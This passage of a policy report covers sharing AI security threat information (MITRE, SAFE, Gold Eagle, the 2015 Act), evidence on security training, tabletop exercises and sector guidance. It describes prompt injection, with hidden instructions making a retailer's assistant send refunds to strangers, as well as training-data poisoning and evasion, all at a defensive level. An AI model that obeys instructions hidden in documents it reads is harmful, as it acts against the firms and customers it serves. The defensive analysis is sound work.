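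MITRE's scheme comes closest to making access to shared data depend on contributing. Any organisation can report an incident through a website. MITRE removes identifying details and considers the reporting organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives the data. More than 15 organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, helped set up the scheme. The furniture retailer could report its fake receipt there, but would not have received a warning through the scheme beforehand.

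In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House recommended creating an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information on AI security threats across critical infrastructure. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the sharing schemes open to companies but does not mention an AI-ISAC, which suggests that the center had not opened by September 2026.

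SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, is a proposal from members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations that the chip company NVIDIA leads. According to Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the draft calls for:

- confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses
- prompt notice to any organisation affected
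- reviews of everything involved in an incident, including the model, its safeguards, its tools and the people in charge
- independent management, so that no single supplier controls the findings

SAFE might also publish tests and detection rules that other organisations could reuse. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that reports of near misses would be the most valuable, because an AI agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news.

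The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, wrote in August that there was "no broadly adopted community framework" for sharing AI failures confidentially. MITRE's scheme had been open for nearly two years by then, so the remark suggests that few organisations were using it. But the foundation was promoting SAFE, so it had a reason to emphasise the lack of one.

### Gold Eagle

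On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury 30 days to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days late. It is a response to models such as Mythos, which can find software flaws faster than programmers can fix them. Mayer Brown notes that taking part is voluntary.

Gold Eagle receives reports through an existing system at Carnegie Mellon University. Software there removes duplicates and ranks the reports by priority. A senior White House official said that a team of industry and government engineers would then help fix the flaws, according to Egypt Independent's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026). The process is meant to keep twenty companies from each spending a week on the same flaw.

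The White House has not named the members. Its cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said they included developers of open-source AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group* (2026). SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative* (2026) reported that Anthropic was likely to take part. At the launch, officials had not explained how they would protect sensitive data or which agency would be in charge day to day.

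Despite its name, the clearinghouse is mainly for flaws that AI finds, not for attacks on AI. It could handle a flaw in a package that connects a language model to a firm's email, because a programmer can correct the package. It is less suited to a sentence that hijacks AI assistants, since there may be no faulty version to replace. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* also advises companies to report active incidents through existing channels, so the furniture retailer would have to use those to report that its assistant was sending refunds to strangers.

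Security specialists interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch disagreed about whether the clearinghouse was worth having. Katie Moussouris, who has long worked on the disclosure of software flaws, said it could provide "real value if it is executed well". But she thought the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts and that reports could wait weeks or months without more money. She also warned that a single store of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target for hackers.

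Alex Stamos, security chief at the software security company Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in. He said Congress had already given this job to CISA and that the administration should restore the agency's staff instead. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, expected most researchers to keep reporting flaws to a product's supplier first. He supported a government role in telling people about flaws and what to do about them. Chainguard, IBM and the Linux Foundation have launched their own projects to coordinate fixes, so some of the industry's criticism comes from people with competing projects.

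Gold Eagle also faces the problem shown in the payoff table. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* quotes a former government security chief who thought industry participation could be one of Gold Eagle's biggest challenges. Moussouris proposed that officials record a baseline now so they can later tell whether the clearinghouse has helped.

### The 2015 Act

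The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is meant to make reporting less risky for American companies. People often call it CISA 2015, although it has nothing to do with the running of the agency CISA. A company that shares threat information in line with the Act gets several protections:

- Nobody can successfully sue it for sharing the information.
- It does not break antitrust law by sharing the information with competitors.
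- Regulators can't use the information to take enforcement action against it.
- The public can't obtain the information through a freedom of information request.

In return, the company has to remove personal details that it knows are unrelated to the threat.

These protections apply to "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures, terms Congress defined before language models were in use. A hidden instruction that hijacks an assistant probably counts as an indicator, because the Act covers methods of exploiting a security weakness. Distillation is more doubtful, because a distiller asks questions and reads the answers as any customer would, and the Act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer's terms of service. Fake accounts and disguised traffic may take a campaign outside that exclusion, but a cautious lawyer could still object.

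In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an exchange for security companies, said there was a good argument that the current definitions covered much of what AI requires. He still thought Congress should update them to include distillation.

In Pape (2026), *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, a lawyer warns that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting its flaws to Gold Eagle. For example, a customer who later lost money might argue that the report proved the bank had known about the flaw. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says the Act's protections should matter to participants, but advises those unsure of them to look for protection in the clearinghouse's contract terms.

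Antitrust law especially worries AI developers because the six members of the Frontier Model Forum are also competitors. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. That should reassure developers who exchange the internet addresses of fraudulent accounts. They would face more legal risk if they agreed not to serve a particular reseller, because that could look like a boycott.

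The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it through temporary spending laws. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026. On 8 December, House members introduced a spending bill that would extend the Act to 19 March 2027, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

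Members of both parties support a longer renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked one because he wants to add a ban on government pressure over social media posts. In November, business groups asked Congress to include a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Paul's opposition may stop blocking renewal in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Maggie Hassan, whom Matishak expects to lead the committee, has co-sponsored a bill to renew the Act for ten years.

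Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organisations from starting to share. If he is right, the uncertainty is a bigger problem for AI threat exchanges than for established ISACs, because the AI exchanges still have to recruit most of their members.

### What went wrong with an earlier scheme

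The Department of Homeland Security has run a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing since 2016. It passes technical signs of an attack, such as internet addresses, directly from one organisation's computers to another's. Members can receive these signs without contributing any.

The results resemble the first payoff table. Nextgov reported in 2018 that about 190 companies and other outside organisations were receiving information from the service, but only six were sending any.

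The department's inspector general found in *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing* (2020) that the service had gained members and carried more information, but that much of it lacked the context people needed to act. A hospital that receives only a list of internet addresses, for example, cannot tell who is using them, what they are after or whether an address now belongs to an innocent business, so its security team has to investigate each one or ignore them all.

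The inspector general reported in *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information* (2024) that membership of CISA's threat-sharing service fell from 304 to 135 in the two years to 2022, and that the number of indicators shared fell by 93%. The service depended on a few members, which made it vulnerable when a large contributor stopped sharing because of security concerns. CISA had no plan for recruiting and keeping others.

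Exchanges of information about AI threats may need to include even more context. An attacker can reword a hidden instruction in seconds, so members who search only for the original sentence would miss the next version. Members also need to know what the assistant could do and which safeguard failed, which are the details a victim is most reluctant to give. Legal protection alone is unlikely to solve this, since the 2015 Act was in force throughout the service's decline.

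### The proposed fusion centre

Hersman proposes a fusion centre for AI threats, where analysts from different organisations would combine what they know. In the earlier example of the engineer's password, the NSA's analyst and someone from the AI developer could check the login records together within an hour.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends that the government choose one office to bring together what is known about AI risks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues for sharing national security intelligence with leading developers, and the Center for a New American Security recommends expanding information-sharing with the AI industry. Officials could carry out the last two recommendations without creating a new centre.

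Meserole argues for relying on existing channels because the people who use them already trust each other, while a new institution would take time to build. Critics of Gold Eagle made the same argument about CISA. Opponents can also point to the fusion centres that American states and cities set up after the attacks of September 2001. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee examined reports from these centres, called the intelligence "oftentimes shoddy, rarely timely" and found no case in which it had helped to stop a terrorist plot. The centres dealt with a very different threat, but they show that analysts can share an office and still produce little useful intelligence.

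The United States also set up a national centre for cyber intelligence in 2015, under President Obama. In 2025, the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to end it as a separate body and move its work elsewhere.

The dispute over Mythos and Fable is the best recent argument for a new fusion centre. Anthropic already had a channel to CAISI, yet the company and the government could not agree on what Amazon's researchers had found. But officials may never have asked CAISI, and if they don't consult the experts in their own department, they might not consult a fusion centre either.

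A centre that handled secret intelligence would also have to limit who could take part. It could help leading developers and perhaps large infrastructure operators, but smaller organisations such as shops and town councils would learn only what officials agreed to release, much as they do now.

### Firms outside every exchange

The furniture retailer is too small for most of these arrangements and in the wrong industry for others. It doesn't develop models, so it can't join the Frontier Model Forum, and it doesn't run critical infrastructure, so Gold Eagle and the AI-ISAC are not meant for it. It could report to MITRE only after noticing an attack. An American ISAC serves retail and hospitality companies, and the British government launched a free exchange called CISP in 2013, but both deal with cyber threats in general. The retailer would also need someone with time to read the warnings.

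Small infrastructure operators are, in principle, better placed. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* notes that Trump's June order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get easier access to security tools. This access helps them defend against attackers who use AI more than it helps them protect their own AI. In November, the White House's AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). If a hospital's AI assistant obeyed a handwritten note on a scanned form, the incident would not obviously count as an AI-powered attack.

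AI developers outside the Forum's six members also have few places to exchange threat information. The United States assigns a government agency to each critical infrastructure sector, but AI is not one of those sectors. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that calls for the government to add AI to the list and put CISA in charge. This could give smaller developers an official contact, but it would do little for their customers.

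The software company that built the retailer's assistant may be the most important firm missing from these exchanges. It could protect hundreds of shops at once by changing how the assistant handles attachments, even though it doesn't train leading models or run infrastructure. IT providers could also join an exchange on behalf of their customers. The Traffic Light Protocol lets them pass a TLP:AMBER warning to clients who need it, so one subscription and one person who reads the reports could serve two hundred small firms.

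## Training and exercises

A warning about an attack on AI helps a firm only if somebody there can act on it. Staff who use AI tools, engineers who build with models, and the security teams and executives who handle incidents need to know different things, so a single course would probably not serve any of them well.

| Audience | What they need to learn | A practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who use AI tools | That text an assistant reads can contain instructions, and whom to tell if it behaves oddly | Make a test assistant do something odd and count how many staff report it |
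| Engineers | How poisoning, evasion and prompt injection work, and how to limit what a hijacked model can do | Give them a flawed design to repair, then attack the result |
| Security teams and executives | Who may switch the system off, which records to save and whom to call | Rehearse an incident against the clock |

At a furniture retailer that uses an AI assistant to handle refunds, a returns clerk can notice a strange refund but can't change what the assistant has access to. An engineer at the software company that built the assistant can make that change. The retailer's owner has to decide in advance who may stop refunds on a Saturday night.

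A quiz at the end of a course is easier to run than any of these tests, but it shows less. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reviews earlier research in which people scored better on security quizzes just after training, but the improvement disappeared within four or five months.

### The Carnegie Mellon survey

Few researchers have studied how to teach people about attacks on AI. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes two small studies, one of professionals and one of students at Carnegie Mellon University. The first was a survey of 12 people who worked in security or machine learning, recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university message board for alumni.

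The researchers concluded that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, and that a background in machine learning made no difference. They appear to have measured concern by asking how relevant security is to machine learning. Of the seven people who had studied security, one answered "extremely relevant" and six "moderately relevant", while three of the five who had not studied it answered "extremely relevant". So the people who had studied security were less likely to choose the strongest answer.

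The statistics don't support the conclusion either. Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a result at least as unusual as the observed one if background makes no difference. There are 792 ways to pick seven people out of 12. Of these, 28 would produce exactly the observed answers, and 57 would produce those answers or others that are equally or less likely. The test therefore gives 57 ÷ 792, or about 0.07. They reported 28 ÷ 792, or 0.035, which is below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

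The same correction changes their other results:

| Background | Reported figure | Full test |
|---|---|---|
| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Education in machine learning | 0.056 | 0.07 |
| Years of work in security | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.73 |

After the correction, none of the four results is below the threshold, and security education and machine learning education look alike. The privacy figure is also miscalculated, since the paper's formula gives 0.18 rather than 0.001.

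Even a correct test can show very little with 12 people. Three people without a security education answered "extremely relevant". If one of them had answered "moderately relevant" instead, the result for security education would have risen from 0.07 to 0.31. Boenisch and colleagues studied a larger sample and found that awareness of attacks increased with years of work in machine learning. Awareness is different from concern, but their result is a better guide to whether experience with models matters.

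Seven of the 12 professionals in the survey kept up with threats to machine learning, mostly through social media, blogs and online courses. Several thought employers should give machine learning engineers technical training in security.

### The student challenges

For the second study, the researchers built two capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are puzzles that reveal a hidden code when solved. They recruited 15 students by advertising for "security or CTF enthusiasts" and paid each $50 for an hour. Ten specialised in information security and only two in AI, so the sample included few people like the engineers who most need to learn about poisoning.

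Both challenges involved a fictional bakery, and students had 15 minutes for each. In the first, they typed sentences into a program that retrained itself after every entry, until it could sort six test sentences into product categories with more than 80% confidence. This showed how users' input can change a model, but it did not require an attack. In the second, they had to poison a chatbot's training data so that the chatbot would mistake the bakery's best-selling cookie for something else. Twelve students solved the first challenge, and none solved the second.

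The students rated four statements from 1 to 5 before and after the challenges:

- Their interest in learning more about machine learning did not change.
- They agreed slightly less that such challenges are a good way to learn about security.
- They agreed more that the challenges are a good way to learn about other subjects, such as machine learning.
- More of them rejected the claim that machine learning and security are unrelated.

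These are measures of attitude. The questionnaire also asked students whether they felt they had learned something, but nobody tested what they knew. There was no comparison group, so an hour of any activity about AI security might have changed their answers in the same way. Kakkad and colleagues' conclusion that the challenges are effective at engaging interest is modest but still goes somewhat beyond these results. To measure knowledge, they could have given students a new dataset a month later and asked them to find the poisoned examples.

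The study found a gap in existing teaching. Nine of the 15 students had used capture-the-flag platforms to learn about attacks on websites, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning that way.

### What phishing experiments found

The evidence on ordinary security training is much stronger, because employers can send thousands of staff a fake phishing email and count who clicks. In the usual method, called embedded training, anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining the mistake.

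Ho and colleagues analysed one of the best experiments, in which UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023. It randomly assigned them to a control group, whose members saw only an error page if they clicked, or to one of four groups that saw different kinds of training.

On average, trained staff clicked on the emails 1.7 percentage points less often. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as which emails people received, training reduced the odds of a click by 9.5%, with a plausible range of 5% to 14%. The effect is probably real, but the choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of staff clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to holiday policy.

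The improvement might give a firm little protection. On average across the ten emails, 13.8% of the control group clicked. If 20 people receive such an email and decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95% without training (1 − 0.862²⁰) and about 92% with it (1 − 0.879²⁰).

The effect was small partly because few people read the training. More than half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later, although they may have been more careful anyway. The hospital's compulsory annual course made no visible difference, as staff who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

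Other large studies also cast doubt on phishing training. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that embedded training could make people more likely to fall for phishing. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), examined which parts of the training work. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, training helped a little, but no more than an email warning staff of the consequences of failing again, so its benefit may come more from the reminder than from the content.

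Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees of a financial technology company who completed the experiment. Staff in the training groups had to watch lectures and complete a quiz, and half of them also did interactive exercises. Neither version had a significant effect on how many people clicked on simulated phishing emails or reported them. Harder emails raised the click rate from 7% to 15%.

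This experiment can't rule out a small benefit, however. The control group had only 462 people, so the comparison has a margin of error of about three percentage points. An improvement as small as the hospital's could easily have gone unnoticed.

Early results can also overstate the effect of training. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a poster based on about 4,000 people, found that interactive training increased reporting of phishing by 37%. Rozema and Davis found no significant effect in the larger study.

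Universities also struggle with repeat clickers. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff and estimated that clicking on one email and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The effect was stronger when the two emails used similar methods of persuasion, when a useful lesson should have helped most. Training pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect. The university did not assign the training at random, so these estimates depend more on statistical assumptions than those from the hospital.

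### How far the results apply to attacks on AI

Teaching staff to spot prompt injection will probably work even less well than teaching them to spot phishing. A phishing email has to persuade the person who reads it, but a hidden instruction can work once it reaches an AI assistant, and the employee may never see it. Software could display the hidden text, but *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) warns that users might not understand or reject it. An attacker can also spread an instruction across several documents that each look harmless.

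Reporting is a more promising skill to teach, because a single report can alert the whole firm. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports quickly revealed new phishing campaigns without creating too much work. Rozema and Davis examined different combinations of fake email and staff group at the financial technology company. In 36% to 55% of these combinations, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked, whether or not staff had received training.

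Staff reporting works best in large firms. In the university study by Hydari and colleagues, 5.6% of emails led to a report. At that rate, a firm with 200 staff would get about 11 reports of an attack that reached everyone, but a shop with five staff would have only about a 25% chance of getting any. Reports about AI would also include many false alarms, because assistants often make mistakes when no attacker is involved.

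The phishing results are least relevant to engineers, because an engineer can make a single decision with a lasting effect, while office staff have to judge every email they open, often when busy with something else. If a course persuades an engineer to require human approval for refunds over £20, customers continue to benefit even after she has forgotten the course. Training could also bring model builders together with security staff, who often work separately. One professional in the Carnegie Mellon survey recommended "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders test a system together. These are reasons to expect better results from training engineers, but no large experiment has confirmed that it works better.

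No published experiment appears to have taught people to recognise prompt injection and then tested whether they could. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) comes closest. It examines a game in which players attack one another with prompt injection, looking at whether victims reuse the attacks they received and whether they change their defences after a breach. Unlike most office staff, these players chose to think about attacks. The study also raises a difficulty for trainers, because a prompt injection is only text and anyone who sees a real example in a lesson can copy it.

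*TrainShield* (2026) tests software that gives security advice at the moment someone does something risky. Volunteers used it for about two weeks and gave it ratings of around 4 out of 5, including for how much it raised their awareness of risk. The study did not measure whether they behaved more safely. Employees in earlier studies also liked phishing exercises, as Ho and colleagues note, so good ratings are weak evidence that training works.

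### The 2024 tabletop exercises

Security teams and executives often practise through tabletop exercises. An organiser describes an invented incident in stages, and participants discuss what they would do at each stage. An exercise can show that a firm has no plan, but it doesn't test the firm's technical defences because nobody touches a real system.

CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative held the US government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents on 13 June 2024. CISA said more than 50 specialists took part in the four-hour exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, from agencies including the FBI and the NSA and companies such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies observed, according to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*. The companies CISA named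 were all technology or security firms, with no hospitals, banks or retailers that only use AI.

The participants worked through an attack on an AI system in three parts. They discussed what counts as an AI incident, what information they would need from each other and how companies and agencies should work together. Clayton Romans, the CISA official in charge, told CyberScoop that one purpose was to establish a common vocabulary with companies new to the field.

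Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, hosted the second exercise in San Francisco that autumn. The exercise simulated an AI security incident aimed at financial services, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats*. This time the participants included critical infrastructure operators adding AI to their systems, and they tested a draft of CISA's playbook. CISA later said about 150 specialists had taken part in the two exercises, which suggests the second was about twice the size of the first.

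The main product of the exercises was the finished playbook, which has one checklist for reporting attacks and another for reporting flaws. The exercises may also have built trust. Eric Wenger of Cisco told Axios that they let companies look officials "in the eye" and understand how those officials would use confidential information. But CISA published no measure of how well participants handled the incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether the participants would now respond better. Most of the praise in CISA's announcements came from companies that took part.

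Participants disagreed about how unusual AI incidents are. Some told Axios that attacks on AI systems need a different response plan from ordinary hacking (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). One participant, blogging as josephtlucas in *Thoughts*, supported the exercise but suspected that each industry could adapt its existing procedures. He also thought that companies might withhold information because the risks of sharing it outweighed the benefits, rather than because they lacked a channel for sharing it.

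Both views have some merit. If the retailer's assistant sent refunds to strangers, staff would call the bank, as after any fraud. But an ordinary fraud plan wouldn't include saving the documents the assistant had read, which may be the only evidence of how the attack worked.

An exercise about AI may not cover attacks on AI. FS-ISAC (2024), the financial sector's threat exchange, invited members to an October 2024 exercise in which an attacker used deepfakes and trading algorithms to destroy public confidence in financial firms. A bank could rehearse this AI-enabled attack thoroughly without considering what would happen if someone hijacked its own chatbot.

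Smaller organisations can still use the scenario from CISA's first exercise, which the agency published. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* drew it to the attention of American water companies. The furniture retailer could run a simpler exercise, in which the head of IT spends an hour asking colleagues what they would do if refunds started going to strangers at 9 p.m. on a Saturday. They might discover that only the supplier can switch off the refund function, and that its helpline is closed until Monday.

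### Legal duties and official programmes

Many employers already have to train staff in security, including American healthcare organisations, which must do so under the health privacy law HIPAA. At UC San Diego Health, the compulsory annual course had no detectable effect on which employees clicked on phishing links. A regulator that checked only attendance would have missed this, because an average of 84% of employees were up to date with the course.

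Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers and deployers of AI systems to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI have a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The Act defines this as the skills and understanding to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. It doesn't prescribe a course or an exam, and the definition doesn't mention attacks. A firm could therefore reasonably offer a lesson on biased or invented answers and leave out prompt injection.

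In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing the AI Act's literacy duty on firms and instead requiring the Commission and national governments to encourage AI literacy. Firms may need to check guidance from 2025 against the Act's current text.

US President Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered a training curriculum for national security agencies. The curriculum may improve the agencies' advice, but it is for their own staff, not the firms they warn.

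Small firms appear to offer little training on AI security. IT Brief UK's *Small firms lag on AI security training, survey finds* (2026) reports that 10% of 250 British sole traders and small business owners provided such training, while 44% worried that using AI without proper safeguards could expose them to cyber threats. MoneySuperMarket, a price comparison site with an interest in business insurance, ran the survey.

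The 10% figure probably makes small firms look more careless than they are. Sole traders may have no staff to train, and only 15% of respondents used AI for administration and 19% for marketing strategy. But "AI security training" could just mean telling staff not to paste customers' details into a chatbot, which would not prepare them for an attack on the firm's own AI assistant.

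## Sector guidance, codes and binding rules

A bank that reads general advice on AI security still has to work out which attacks matter to it, which existing duties cover them and who should act. A regulator or trade body can do that work once for a whole industry. Finance has the most detailed guidance of this kind, while many industries made up of small firms appear to have none.

### How general advice becomes a duty

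Suppose a bank's AI assistant reads documents that loan applicants upload. General guidance warns that an applicant could hide instructions for the assistant in one of them. A regulator could tell banks that this attack applies to lending, add it to the supplier checks they must already do, and make the head of lending responsible for keeping the test results. The compliance officer would then only need to ask for those results.

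The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework similarly adapts NIST's voluntary, cross-industry framework for managing AI risks, as the US Treasury explains in *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. They turned NIST's general advice into 230 "control objectives", which are things a firm should be able to show it does. Many specify who is responsible and what evidence would satisfy an auditor.

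The framework includes a questionnaire about how far a firm has adopted AI and groups its controls by stage of adoption, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. A small lender therefore doesn't have to start with all 230.

### Finance

The US Treasury released an AI framework for financial services in February 2026. It covers data, testing, suppliers and consumer protection as well as attacks. It creates no legal duties, but ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) predicts that examiners, auditors and companies negotiating contracts will refer to it.

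Cory Wilson, a Treasury official, said the new resources were particularly for small and mid-sized institutions, according to MeriTalk. In the US Treasury's 2024 report *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, respondents had already described smaller firms as short of resources and dependent on outside suppliers. Documenting all 230 controls would take one person about 12 weeks if each took two hours.

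There appear to be no figures yet on how many firms use the framework. Nearly 50 institutions were using an earlier cyber security profile from the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body that also worked on the new framework, according to American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*. The United States has more than 4,000 banks. The users may include some of the largest, so the profile may protect a much bigger share of customers than of banks.

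New York's financial regulator can put more pressure on firms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) describes two letters that the regulator sent firms on 21 May 2026. The letters are advice, but a bank that ignores them takes a legal risk. Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* reports that the regulator has cited earlier letters in settlements with firms that broke its cyber security regulation, Part 500.

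However, the letters are mainly about attackers who use AI to find and exploit software flaws. The regulator recommends fixing flaws faster, mapping dependence on suppliers and checking AI-written code. It also says its advice goes beyond the legal minimum "in some instances" but, as Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* points out, does not say which, so a cautious bank may treat every recommendation as compulsory.

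British regulators have asked for less. The FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury on advanced AI models and cyber resilience. They said it was not intended to create new expectations. The Bank has made AI a supervisory priority for 2026 and plans another survey of how regulated firms use it, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*. The survey would be a good opportunity to ask whether firms have tested their assistants against hidden instructions.

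Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence in itself, but MAS can consider it when judging how well a firm manages risk.

The requirements for oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and those for controls throughout an AI system's life follow a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Under the draft version, even firms that made little use of AI would have needed a basic policy on it, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*.

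A Singaporean bank is also accountable for AI that a supplier develops or runs for it (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). This gives the bank a reason to ask suppliers about attacks it might otherwise never hear of. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance for AI agents (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026). The delay matters because agents can do the most damage if someone hijacks them.

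Trade bodies and working groups have tried to make Singapore's guidance easier to use. In March 2026 the country's bank association published a handbook on safeguards for generative AI, four days after MAS released a toolkit with case studies from banks and insurers, as described in Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*.

### Health

Some of the most specific health guidance is for makers of medical devices. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on devices that contain AI. Its examples of threats include data poisoning, evasion and model theft. In an evasion attack, someone might subtly alter a scan so that the model misses a tumour.

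The draft doesn't bind manufacturers, but the FDA can enforce related duties. Since 2023, American law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for dealing with security flaws and a list of the software the devices contain. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks them.

Hospitals also use AI that is not a medical device, such as an assistant that summarises referral letters. The health privacy law HIPAA requires American hospitals to assess risks to electronic patient records, including any that the assistant can read. But HIPAA's security rule dates from 2003, long before hospitals had language models, so a hospital has to work out for itself that a referral letter could contain instructions aimed at the assistant. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American industry body, previewed guidance on AI security in November 2025 that could help.

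The NHS in England has written to its suppliers about their shared responsibility for cyber security and plans to deal with them more directly, according to HTN, a health technology news site. The letter covers cyber security generally. A hospital that wanted its suppliers to test for prompt injection would probably have to put that in a contract.

### Industrial control systems

Power stations, factories and waterworks run on operational technology (OT), the equipment and software that control physical processes. In December 2025, cyber agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, jointly published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. The guidance advises operators of critical infrastructure to understand AI's risks, decide whether they need it, set up oversight and prepare for failure.

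The guidance is more about AI that fails by itself than about attacks. Of the ten risks in its main table, one deals directly with attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection. Most of the others concern problems such as inaccurate models, false alarms and staff who lose the skill to run equipment by hand. Elsewhere the agencies mention data poisoning and evasion, and advise operators to plan for "malicious activity directed against an AI system".

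The agencies' most useful defence works against both attacks and accidents. A power company that wants AI to predict when a generator will fail should send sensor readings out of the control network to the AI, without giving the AI a standing connection back in. An engineer then decides whether to act on the prediction. Someone who hijacked the AI could still give the engineer bad advice, but would have no standing connection through which to reach the generator's controls. The agencies also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

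The agencies include a fictional assessment of such a system, which is meant to predict equipment failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. The only risk the assessment lists is that the company might replace equipment too early. An attacker would be more likely to want the model to miss a real fault, so a company that copied the example could overlook the more dangerous case.

Operators often get AI inside equipment they buy, and the agencies suggest what to demand from the seller:

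- a list of the software components, and where the AI models run
- notice if the seller finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- limits on using the operator's data for training
- a way to switch the AI features off

Operators don't have to follow this guidance, although some have separate legal duties on cyber security. *CISA’s Tips on Securely Integrating AI in OT Points the Way* (2025), by market analysts at GovWin, told suppliers to prepare for specific contract requirements. WaterISAC sent *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) to American water companies the day after the guidance came out. The companies could therefore have read it, but this doesn't show that they changed anything.

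The agencies also acknowledge that international AI standards mostly cover office computer systems, so an engineer can't simply apply them to a turbine.

### Defence contracting

Arms suppliers face strict rules on cyber security but few on attacks on AI. In November 2025 the Pentagon began adding its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification requirements to contracts. Suppliers that handle sensitive but unclassified information generally have to meet 110 requirements from a NIST standard. For example, these limit who can log in to the computer that stores a model's training data, but they don't require the supplier to check the data for backdoors.

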